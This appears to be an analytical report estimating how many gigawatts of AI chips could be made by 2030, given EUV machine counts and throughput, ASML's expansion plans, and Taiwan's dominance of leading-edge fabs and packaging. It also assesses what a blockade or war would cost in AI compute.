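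The assumption that matters most for 2030 is AI's share of advanced wafers. The 20% figure now looks low, though it looked high in 2025, when the four main designers' accelerators used about 12% of advanced wafers. If AI takes nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, as SemiAnalysis forecast, it will use about 1.2 million 3 nm wafers, more than a third of all the advanced wafers made for 2025's chips. Epoch AI had considered it plausible that Nvidia would outbid Apple and take over the newest nodes, but left this out of its main forecast. As an upper bound, it calculated that if GPUs took all of TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and below, the largest possible training run would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

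### From a gigawatt of chips to EUV machines

If AI can take most of the newest wafers, the next question is how many wafers the world's equipment could produce. Patel expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029, and his calculation starts from the wafers in one gigawatt of Rubin chips:

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
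| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 0.1 million |
| DRAM, including HBM | 170,000 | about 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer, for one layer. A 3 nm wafer needs 20 passes. Patel gives only a combined total for 5 nm and DRAM wafers, but the layer counts in Live in the Future's blog post *Semiconductor Math* suggest that a 5 nm wafer takes about 14. That leaves about five for each DRAM wafer.

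Memory would then account for about two-fifths of the EUV work in a gigawatt of AI chips. Memory makers had a similar share of ASML's outstanding orders at the end of 2025, at 40% by value, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. Those orders, however, cover every kind of lithography machine and every use of memory.

The wafer count also fits what SemiAnalysis has published about Rubin elsewhere. A 3 nm wafer yields a little over six Rubin GPUs, so 55,000 wafers make about 350,000. Each GPU would draw just under 3 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

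Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

Passes per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

Two million passes therefore need about 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5.

The world had 250–300 EUV machines in March 2026. Patel expected ASML to make 70 that year, 80 the next and about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to roughly 700. Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.5 machines, so if all 700 worked only on AI chips, they could make about 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

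The three and a half EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would therefore barely change the price of a data centre. If the number of machines limits AI compute, it will be because ASML can't make them quickly enough, not because chipmakers can't afford them.

### How fast EUV machines run in real fabs

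The most doubtful number in the calculation is 75 wafers an hour, since ASML rates its machines at two to three times that speed. Paul van Gerven, in the trade magazine Bits & Chips, puts the NXE:3800E at over 220 wafers an hour and the previous model at 160. Most of the standard EUV machines ASML sold in 2025 were NXE:3800Es, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a figure close to the rating. The essay argues that AI is very unlikely to be doing nearly all human work cheaply by 2043, and it considers chip production as one of the obstacles. It assumes that each machine processes 160 wafers an hour with 84% uptime, which gives nearly 1.2 million passes a year, twice Patel's figure. At about 20 EUV passes per wafer, that is enough for about 60,000 wafers. At that rate, the same fleet of 700 machines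 could support over 400 gigawatts a year.

Real fabs have run far below this rate. Fred Chen summarises figures that ASML presented at an industry conference in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. Between 92 and 102 machines exposed about 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021, or roughly 50 per machine per hour, averaged around the clock. The peak output was 2,500 wafers per machine in a day, or about 104 an hour.

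ASML's later data suggest an even lower rate. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen 2023) fits a curve through five published totals of wafers exposed between 2019 and 2022 to estimate output in each quarter. The estimates for the average machine exceed 1,000 wafers a day in a couple of quarters, but the most recent is only 904, or under 40 an hour. That last figure is uncertain because the curve is a quartic, which can pass exactly through any five points, and the slope at the end of such a curve can be misleading. Still, no reasonable curve through the data would give anything close to 160 an hour.

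Patel's 75 passes an hour applies only while a machine is running. Allowing for downtime, it falls to about 68, compared with 40–50 in the field data. Newer machines account for much of the difference. If the NXE:3800E is faster in practice by the same proportion as in its rating, 40–50 an hour becomes about 55–70. Live in the Future also cites a planning rule, which it attributes to ASML in 2018, that a fab needs one EUV machine per layer for every 45,000 wafers it starts each month, which implies about 62 passes an hour. Patel's rate is therefore reasonable, if slightly generous for a fleet that will still include many old machines.

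How much faster the machines could run depends on why they run so far below their rating. One possible reason is the dose, the amount of light energy that falls on each square centimetre of the wafer. ASML's ratings assume 30 millijoules. At low doses, random variation in the light can cause defects, so a chipmaker may use a higher dose, which makes each exposure take longer. Chen suggests that doses could exceed 100 millijoules. Another possible reason is that the mirror that collects the light degrades. In 2021, its performance dropped by about 10% in 46 days of use.

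The machines may also have spent much of their time idle or working on research wafers. Chen calculated that if they ran at 120 wafers an hour or more whenever they were in use, they must have been idle over 60% of the time. Chipmakers could use any idle time in a rush for AI chips, but they couldn't cut the dose without risking more defects. Idle time probably explains part of the gap, because some chipmakers have since managed to use their machines more. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gives this as one reason ASML's service revenue grew in 2025.

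Better light sources could raise the speed further. Customers ran them at 250 watts in 2021. Patel expects ASML to go from 500 watts to 1,000, but he left such improvements out of his calculation for simplicity. A fleet average of 100 passes an hour by 2030 is possible if chipmakers upgrade many of their older machines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' assumptions amount to 134 passes an hour after downtime, well above the 2021 peak.

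### Changing the other assumptions

The whole calculation fits in one line:

Gigawatts a year = machines × AI's share of their time × passes per machine per year ÷ passes per gigawatt

The table changes Patel's assumptions one at a time, then two together. His own case comes to about 205 gigawatts before rounding.

| Assumption | Patel's value | Alternative | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 700 | 535 | 160 |
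| AI's share of their time | 100% | 60% | 125 |
| EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 20 | 25 | 180 |
| Passes per hour, after downtime | 68 | 50 | 155 |
| Passes per hour, after downtime | 68 | 100 | 305 |
| Passes per hour, after downtime | 68 | 134 | 410 |
| Machines and AI's share together | 700 and 100% | 535 and 60% | 95 |

Heise reports that chips from a new production line reach shops over a year after the lithography machine arrives. This delay reduces the number of machines that will contribute to 2030 output. A machine that ASML delivers in 2030 will add almost nothing to that year's chips, and most of those delivered in 2029 will come too late to add a full year's output. The fleet at the end of 2028 is therefore a better guide. It would be about 535 machines on the plans ASML announced in July 2026, if none of the old ones retire.

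AI's share of EUV time is harder to estimate, but in 2026 it was probably well below half. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, AI's 1.2 million 3 nm wafers would be enough for about 22 gigawatts and would need fewer than 80 of the world's 250–300 EUV machines. AI chips made on 5 nm, such as Blackwell, add somewhat to that number. The other machines printed phone and PC chips, ordinary memory and test wafers.

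For AI to use 60% of advanced chip capacity in 2030, its share would have to roughly double while total capacity also doubled. This is plausible given how quickly AI has taken over 3 nm production, but AI companies would have to outbid most other buyers of advanced chips. A 100% share would leave no capacity for advanced phone or PC chips.

The number of passes per wafer will probably rise. Live in the Future gives about 25 EUV layers for TSMC's first version of 3 nm, 19 for the cheaper version that followed, and 20–22 for 2 nm. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that ASML expects a further increase at A14, the node after 2 nm, and a larger one at A10. But chips on those nodes do more computing per watt, so gigawatts could fall while compute rose.

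Cautious values (535 machines, a 40% share for AI, 50 passes an hour and 25 passes per wafer) give about 40 gigawatts in 2030. With generous values (an 80% share, 100 passes an hour and 20 passes per wafer), the same machines could support about 185 gigawatts. The central case of 95 gigawatts is roughly four times the 2026 level, or growth of 40–45% a year before any gains from better chips.

A fab needs much more than EUV machines, so their number sets only an upper limit on chip output. Patel's 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, or about 920,000 a month, more than five times TSMC's 3 nm capacity in mid-2026. Patel points out that no company has a node that makes a million wafers a month. Reaching that output would also require new cleanrooms and thousands of other tools.

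The central case needs about 435,000 wafers a month at 3 nm or newer, which is 2.6 times TSMC's 3 nm capacity in mid-2026. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI reasoned that capacity might grow by 27% a year if spending grew by 50%. Four years of such growth would multiply capacity by 2.6. Including its 2 nm lines, TSMC could then supply 95 gigawatts and still have wafers left for other customers, but it would probably fall well short of 200 gigawatts.

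The central case also comes close to Epoch AI's old forecast. Patel puts a Rubin at about 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, five times as many as an H100, so a gigawatt of Rubins is worth about 1.75 million H100s. If output grows steadily from 22 gigawatts in 2026 to 95 in 2030, the total over the five years is about 260 gigawatts, or 450 million H100-equivalents. A developer that owned a quarter of them and used 80% of its share for training would be training on about 90 million, close to Epoch AI's 100 million. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI expected AI to get a much smaller share of the wafers.

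### Why ASML can't simply double its output

An EUV machine has four main parts, and Patel argues that the supply chain for each is slow to expand. Cymer, an ASML-owned company in San Diego, makes the light source. A plant in Connecticut makes the stage that holds the mask. The optics and the stage that holds the wafer come from Europe.

The German company Carl Zeiss makes the most important optics in an EUV machine, the mirrors that focus its light. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small defect or an error in its curve can ruin the pattern on the wafer. By Patel's count, a machine needs about 18 mirrors, so even 60 machines a year require over 1,000. He describes the work as artisanal and guesses that Zeiss has fewer than 1,000 people doing it. New staff need long training, so Zeiss can't double its output by hiring twice as many people.

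The two stages that carry the mask and the wafer are hard to make because they move in opposite directions during an exposure, each accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity, and must stay aligned to within about a nanometre. ASML assembles and tests the whole machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it again. This takes many months.

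ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and a shortage at any one of them can delay the finished machine. Many of these suppliers have their own suppliers, which ASML doesn't control.

The suppliers, which have lived through several booms that ended badly, have also been reluctant to expand. Patel says that each company in the chain plans for a little less demand than its customer does. Nvidia orders slightly fewer chips than an AI developer wants, and the forecast may have halved by the time it reaches a mirror maker.

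ASML's record gives its suppliers some reason for caution. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reports that ASML once planned to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. In 2026, it could make about 65. A supplier that had hired and built for the full 90 would have waited years for the orders.

Within months, a large enough order with a deposit might persuade a cautious supplier to expand, but the shortage of trained people would last longer, because new staff and equipment would still take years to become productive. The effect of an extreme rise in AI revenue is a separate question.

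### ASML's plans in 2026

ASML's plans are already much more ambitious than Patel expected in March. In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines, about 65 in 2026, by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028. Capacity would then be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. These figures exclude high-NA machines, which are newer and more expensive, print finer lines, and are made in much smaller numbers. ASML set the same growth targets for its most advanced DUV machines, which a 3 nm fab also needs.

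By September, ASML was studying how to make even more EUV machines, over 110 in 2028, according to JPMorgan analysts who had met Dassen (Insider Monkey, *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*). In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply would not fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, and that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). ASML did not say how many machines that would mean.

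ASML's statement is good evidence that lithography machines will be scarce for at least two years. Chipmakers can't order the same EUV machine from two suppliers, as they might with memory, so demand is harder to inflate. But rival chipmakers may be planning new lines to win the same customers, and some of the demand would then disappear once one of them won.

Patel thought ASML would make a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. If it makes 110 in 2028, it will reach that rate two years early. If it then stayed at 110 a year, the world would have about 755 machines by the end of 2030, only 8% more than Patel's figure of 700. Doubling output to 220 in 2029 would add enough machines to make chips for about 31 more gigawatts a year, but most of those chips would arrive after 2030.

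Upgrades to existing machines can help sooner. Making a fleet of 535 machines 10% faster would add as much capacity as 53 new machines, about half of ASML's planned output for 2028. Chipmakers are already buying many of these upgrades. Evertiq reports that ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, above its guidance, because of strong demand for upgrades. It had been €2.5 billion in the first quarter.

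ASML needs more floor space for the years after 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September. The company has said it will update its long-term outlook in June 2027, which should show whether it expects to keep growing at 30% a year.

### Will skilled labour or money run out first?

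The shortage of trained people at Zeiss may be an example of a wider limit. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt studied what could hold back AI chip manufacturing over a decade and concluded that a shortage of skilled labour would. They think a large expansion is plausible, but that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to give the world more than 1e36 FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034.

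Negele and colleagues' limit of 1e36 operations is far too high to matter by 2030. A gigawatt of Rubin chips running at full speed for a year performs about 5.5e28 operations at 16-bit precision. If the world had 1,000 gigawatts of them and ran them all for five years, they would perform about 3e32 operations, over 3,000 times less than the limit. The result counts against scenarios in which chip production explodes in the early 2030s, but it is little help in estimating whether the world can make 50 or 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030.

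Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, expects money to run short before chip production becomes the limit. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55 times a year. Part of this growth came from better chips, which gave about 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year, and the rest from spending, which was growing about 2.35 times a year. At that rate of spending growth, the largest system would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, up from $4–5 billion in 2024.

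He considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI first had transformative commercial success. Once spending stopped growing, the power of training systems would grow only through better chips, by 1.4 times a year. Training systems might become about 2,000 times more powerful from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4 times a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

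One commenter replied that fabs would also become a limit around 2028. Another thought Nesov had overestimated the slowdown, and divided growth differently, into chip production, performance per area of silicon and the share of the world's chips used in a single run. This commenter estimated that AI compute could still grow about 1.56 times a year after the boom, from 30% more chips and 20% better ones, partly because chip designers would have to accept lower profits. Nesov answered that lower profits could cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

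Investors have so far been willing to pay for computing on a scale Nesov thought doubtful. In March 2026, Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that is around $500 billion of data centres and chips per company, mostly rented. This doesn't refute Nesov's forecast, which was about a single training system rather than a company's whole fleet.

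At the same prices, 20 gigawatts cost about $1 trillion, which matches Patel's estimate of what the whole supply chain would spend in 2026. The central case for chip production in 2030, 95 gigawatts, would cost about $4.75 trillion, and his 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion. If lower profits for chip designers cut the price by the full 60%, 95 gigawatts would cost $1.9 trillion, about twice the estimated spending for 2026.

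If AI companies' spending stays near its 2026 level, they will buy far fewer chips than could be made with all the EUV machines ASML can build. If spending grows about fivefold at current prices, the supply of machines will limit chip production. Chipmakers seem to expect spending to keep growing, since some have already asked ASML about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

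## How much leading-edge chipmaking is in Taiwan, and what would AI lose without it?

Forecasts of chip supply for 2030 assume that Taiwan's fabs keep running. The island has about two-thirds of the world's capacity at 16 nm and newer, and roughly four-fifths at the 5 nm and 3 nm nodes that most AI chips use. Patel estimates that without Taiwan, the world could make only 10–20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, no more than it made in 2026. Chips already installed elsewhere would keep running, but AI would lose most of its growth in computing power.

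### TSMC's share, Taiwan's share and packaging

Taiwan accounts for about 83% of world chip production at 3–5 nm, if TSMC's first Arizona fab runs at its originally planned capacity. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%, but that includes the Arizona fab, which makes chips on the 5 nm family. TSMC originally planned that fab for 20,000 wafers a month, which would be about 7% of the wafers in Epoch AI's count for 2025. The 90% often quoted as Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is therefore closer to TSMC's share.

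TSMC's share of the foundry industry's revenue is lower, though it reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). These figures cover chips from every node, including the cheap ones in fridges and cars, but leave out the processors that Intel makes for itself. TSMC's wafers cost far more than the average, so its share of wafers is smaller than its share of revenue.

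Taiwan's share of capacity depends on which nodes count as advanced. TrendForce gives Taiwan 66% of capacity at 16/14 nm and newer for 2024, South Korea 11%, the United States 10% and China 9%. But 16 nm dates from the mid-2010s, and the leading accelerators use much newer nodes. For 2023, TrendForce gave Taiwan 68% by this broad definition but 80% of the capacity for processes that use EUV, as van Gerven reports in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*.

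Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity is falling slowly. In March, TrendForce (2025) expected it to drop from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030, when the United States would have 22%. By December, the 2030 forecast was 55% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Since then, TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments by late September.

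A lower share doesn't mean that a shutdown would do less damage. If the world's advanced capacity doubles between 2024 and 2030 while Taiwan's share falls from 66% to 55%, Taiwan's capacity would still grow by two-thirds, and other countries would have more wafers to replace in a shutdown. SemiMedia cites an IDC forecast that overall foundry capacity will grow by 8.4% a year in the United States from 2025 to 2029 and by 2.8% in Taiwan. But Taiwan had 44% of the world total in 2024 and the United States had 6%, so Taiwan would still add more than twice as much capacity as the United States.

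AI depends on Taiwan more for packaging than for making logic chips. Memory makers ship their HBM to TSMC for packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, and its large CoWoS plants are in Taiwan. ASE, which takes some of the overflow, is also Taiwanese. The main exception is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Amkor and Intel also package some chips outside Taiwan. This suggests that at most 94% of AI chips, and probably around 90%, go through Taiwan for packaging. An accelerator that TSMC makes in Arizona but packages in Taiwan depends on the island as much as one made entirely there.

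### Why the fabs are in Taiwan

TSMC began in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips. Its founder, Morris Chang, decided it would make chips for other companies and sell none of its own. Customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor, and a start-up such as Nvidia could sell chips without paying for a fab. TSMC could fill its production lines with orders from many companies, so a bad year for one customer did not leave the lines idle.

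The volume also made TSMC better at making chips. Each chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers must find the right pressure, temperature and mix of chemicals for each step. Every wafer gives them more data on what causes defects. A foundry that runs more wafers can therefore raise its yield sooner, which lowers the cost of each working chip and attracts more orders.

Reaching a node first does not guarantee a larger share of the foundry market. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). In the next quarter, TSMC's share of foundry revenue still rose to a record, and Samsung's fell.

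The rising cost of new nodes has driven out most other competitors. The American foundry GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC both stopped pursuing the newest nodes in 2018. In an earlier interview, Patel argued that Samsung pays for new nodes with money from its memory business, and Intel with money from the processor business it used to dominate. TSMC can pay for them from foundry sales, partly because it keeps its old fabs busy. When new designs move to the next node, older products move onto the production lines they leave. But Patel doubted that even TSMC could have justified 2 nm without demand from AI.

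Much of the knowledge needed to run a fab is in people's heads. Jon Y, who runs the semiconductor video channel Asianometry and took part in the same interview, said that etching specialists learn as apprentices to a master. A source told him that apprentices eventually stopped coming in the United States and the work moved to Taiwan. Universities such as National Tsing Hua, close to TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, still train etching specialists. A fab in another country can buy the same etching machines and still lack people with decades of experience using them.

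Suppliers of chemicals, gases and spare parts have also settled near the fabs. In June 2026, Wei dismissed efforts to build rival clusters in other countries and said that Taiwan's supply chain remained unmatched (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). That opinion is to be expected from the head of the company at the centre of the cluster, but TSMC's behaviour is consistent with it. The company was starting each new node in Taiwan before the law gave it any reason to.

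### Taiwan's export rules

For years, Taiwan's government required chipmakers to keep their most advanced production at home, but it has since changed this policy. J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, said TSMC could decide for itself whether to make 2 nm chips in the United States, according to The Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S*.

In 2025 Taiwan's legislature amended the Industrial Innovation Act, which gave the old policy a firmer legal basis. *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed the government would apply an "N-1" rule, which requires TSMC's fabs abroad to stay at least one generation behind its best process in Taiwan. *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* (heise online) predicted that the rule would have hardly any practical effect,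 because TSMC already used its latest process only in Taiwan.

By December 2025, the government was considering a stricter "N-2" rule, which would require overseas production to stay two generations behind Taiwan's, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Taiwan Considers Tighter Export Rules for Advanced Chip Manufacturing* (2025). Its effect would depend on whether A16, a variant of TSMC's 2 nm process, counts as a separate generation. If it does, TSMC could make 2 nm chips abroad once A14 was in production in Taiwan. If it doesn't, TSMC would have to wait for A10, the node after A14, and could not make even 3 nm chips in Arizona until A14 production had started. This is why 3DTested's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* puts the gap under N-2 at two to four years.

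After TSMC added $100 billion to its planned US investment in July 2026, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

The N-1 rule has done little harm to AI companies so far, because accelerators have usually been a node behind phone chips, but that is changing. Patel expects an AI company, not Apple, to be the first customer for A16, so the rule would cover the chips that AI companies want most.

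### Disruptions lasting days, months or years

Earthquakes are the most frequent threat to Taiwan's fabs, and TSMC has recovered quickly from recent ones. The magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024 was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, yet TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours. It estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion ($90 million) after insurance. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, nearer to its fabs in Tainan, cost about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million). Both losses were well under 1% of a quarter's revenue. Taiwanese newspapers estimated that the 2025 earthquake ruined tens of thousands of wafers, at most a few per cent of a month's output.

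A longer loss of power would do more harm. In September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake cut off electricity to the fabs in Hsinchu for several days. Leading-edge wafers spend about three months in the fab, so an outage that ruined every wafer on the lines would destroy about three months of output, far more than any earthquake has.

A fuel shortage could keep fabs idle for weeks or months without damaging them. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Nearly half its electricity comes from gas, which arrives by ship, and in 2025 the law required gas importers to hold only 11 days' supply. If tankers stopped coming for a month, the government would have to ration power. It would have good reason to favour TSMC, which earns a large part of the island's export income, but the company uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. Fabs can't save much power by slowing production, because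 cleanrooms need it even when no wafers are moving.

Besides fuel, a blockade would cut off the chemicals and blank wafers that fabs need from Japan, spare parts for their machines, and the HBM that packaging plants need from South Korea. It would also stop finished chips from leaving. If the blockade ended without damage, the fabs might restart within weeks or months, but new wafers would still take about five months to become accelerators.

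Destroyed fabs would take years to replace. TSMC normally needs three to five years to bring a new fab to full output, with its staff, suppliers and equipment orders already in place. After a war it might have none of these, so rebuilding could take longer.

Estimates of the economic damage depend heavily on what they include. *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a 2022 report by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. It assumed that Taiwan's trade would stop, and left out sanctions and any military response. In that scenario, companies that rely on Taiwan's chips would lose up to $1.6 trillion of revenue a year.

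Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade would cut world output by 5%, or about $5 trillion. This is more than double Rhodium's figure, partly because it includes knock-on effects on trade and financial markets. Bloomberg put the cost of a war that drew in the United States at about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. Both studies came out before the AI boom of 2025 and 2026, so they probably understate the current cost of losing Taiwan's chips.

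### The effect on AI compute

Patel expects that if a war shut down Taiwan's fabs, Intel and Samsung would make perhaps 10 or 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, compared with the hundreds the world might otherwise have made by the end of the decade. That comparison uses his upper limit of about 200 gigawatts, which he calculated from EUV machines. Against the more likely 95 gigawatts in 2030, the loss would still be about 80–90%.

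Even 10 gigawatts would be hard to reach at first. If companies other than TSMC made 10% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers in 2025, they made roughly 330,000. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for six gigawatts only if every wafer went to AI and the chips were as good as TSMC's. Designers would also need two to three years to move their chips to another foundry. Patel's range is therefore more plausible for 2030, after Samsung and Intel had expanded, than for the first two years of a war. But his range excludes TSMC's Arizona fabs, which could raise it.

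AI companies would also have to compete for capacity at the remaining fabs. In the earlier interview, Patel predicted that within six months carmakers would run out of chips, or governments would take the supply for military use. A deep recession would leave AI companies with less money to outbid other buyers. Memory would be less affected than logic, since SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea. But Micron, the third supplier, has large DRAM fabs in Taiwan, and some HBM stacks need a base die from TSMC. Samsung's foundry also makes base dies, and 蘇 reports that orders for them were growing in the second quarter of 2026.

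The shortfall would grow with every month that production stopped. If total AI compute normally doubles at a steady rate, a complete stop has this effect:

Times below trend = 2^(months stopped ÷ doubling time in months)

With a doubling time of ten months, compute would be at about one-fifth of its trend level after two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of nine months, which would put compute at a little under one-sixth of trend. The table uses the nine-month figure.

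| New supply stops for | Total AI compute, as a share of the trend |
|---|---|
| One week | 98% |
| One month | 93% |
| Three months | 79% |
| One year | 40% |
| Two years | 16% |

Epoch AI's rate is for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not the installed total. The two grow at the same rate after a long period of steady growth, and their rates have been close recently. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total grew faster in 2025, when it tripled. If the trend were tripling every year, a two-year stop in growth would leave the total at one-ninth of its trend level.

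Growth in compute may instead be slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. If compute only doubled each year, it would be at a quarter of the trend level after two years.

A complete stop in supply is the extreme case, since some supply from outside Taiwan would continue. If the world had 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 and followed the central path to 95 gigawatts of new chips a year in 2030, it would have about 85 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 290 at the end of 2030. If Taiwan's output disappeared at the start of 2028 and other countries made 10–20 gigawatts of chips a year, the world would have only 115–145 gigawatts at the end of 2030. The gap in computing power would be larger, because the missing chips would have been the most efficient.

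The chips already in data centres would become more valuable. By March 2026, the existing shortage had led some AI labs to sign contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, though Patel puts the cost of running one at $1.40 an hour. The leading labs could keep growing for a while by renting compute from its current users, since most of the world's AI compute is outside the labs' control.

Better software would also get more from each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over a recent year, while compute grew 2.6 times. Some of that difference may have come from newer chips being better suited to the work, and that part of the gain would not continue without new chips.

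### Could TSMC's engineers rebuild abroad?

The interviewer asked Patel whether airlifting TSMC's process engineers out of Taiwan would remove much of the risk. It would save valuable knowledge, as Liang Mong Song's career shows. Liang was one of TSMC's top researchers. After he lost a contest to lead its research, Jon Y says in the same interview, he went to Samsung and took a group of TSMC's engineers with him. Samsung moved to the leading edge and won a large part of Apple's business.

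TSMC sued Liang over trade secrets and put researchers on night shifts so experiments could run round the clock. It regained the lead within a year or two. Liang later joined SMIC, which also caught up quickly.

But Samsung and SMIC already had fabs, machines and staff when Liang arrived. Engineers evacuated from Taiwan would have far too few production lines to work on. They would have to recreate TSMC's capacity somewhere such as Arizona, which Patel expects to take a long time because TSMC built that capacity over many years.

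The EUV machines could not go with them, since each one fills several planes and takes months to rebuild. If half of the 250–300 machines the world had in March 2026 were in Taiwan, replacing them would take more than the 110 or so machines ASML may build in 2028. ASML might also struggle to build that many, because chipmaking equipment contains chips from Taiwan. Lithography machines don't need the most advanced chips, so ASML could get some of the chips it needs elsewhere.

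Once a blockade had begun, it might be too late to fly thousands of people out. If they left earlier because of a false warning, their departure would shut down the fabs. Many might refuse to leave without their families, and TSMC would also need technicians from its suppliers.

Evacuating TSMC's engineers would help most if the company already had large fabs abroad, with machines installed and local suppliers in place. The engineers could then raise output and yield within months, instead of waiting years for new buildings.

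## Could fabs outside Taiwan make up the difference?

Fabs outside Taiwan can't replace its output before 2030, and they will ease the chip shortage only slightly before 2028. By the end of 2028 they might be able to process about 155,000 leading-edge wafers a month. That would be enough for roughly 34 gigawatts of AI chips a year if AI companies got every wafer and yields matched TSMC's. Other customers will take many of those wafers, and some manufacturers have lower yields, so about 10 gigawatts a year is more realistic.

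Calling fabs outside Taiwan slower can mean that they take longer to build, take longer to reach a good yield, or run an older node than Taiwan's. TSMC's Arizona fabs have good yields, but they have taken a long time to build and they run older nodes. Samsung and Intel already sell 2 nm-class chips but have had trouble with yield.

### Construction time and cost

On Exyte's averages, a fab takes about 20 months to go from permits to first wafers in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States. Individual projects give a rough idea of how Japan compares. The times in the table run from the start of construction to volume production, except for Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, where they run to the first chips.

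| Fab | Node | Building began | Production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taichung, Taiwan | A14 | November 2025 | 2028 (planned) | 2–3 years |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 12–28 nm | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
| TSMC, Dresden, Germany | 12–28 nm | August 2024 | Late 2027 (planned) | About 3 years 4 months |
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
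| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | Over 4½ years |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | 2022 | 2027 (planned) | About 5 years |

The Taichung start date comes from AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm "A14" Fab on November 5* (2025), which also gives 2027 for risk production (the trial runs before volume production). Kumamoto and Dresden make simpler chips than the other fabs, so they should have been quicker to equip.

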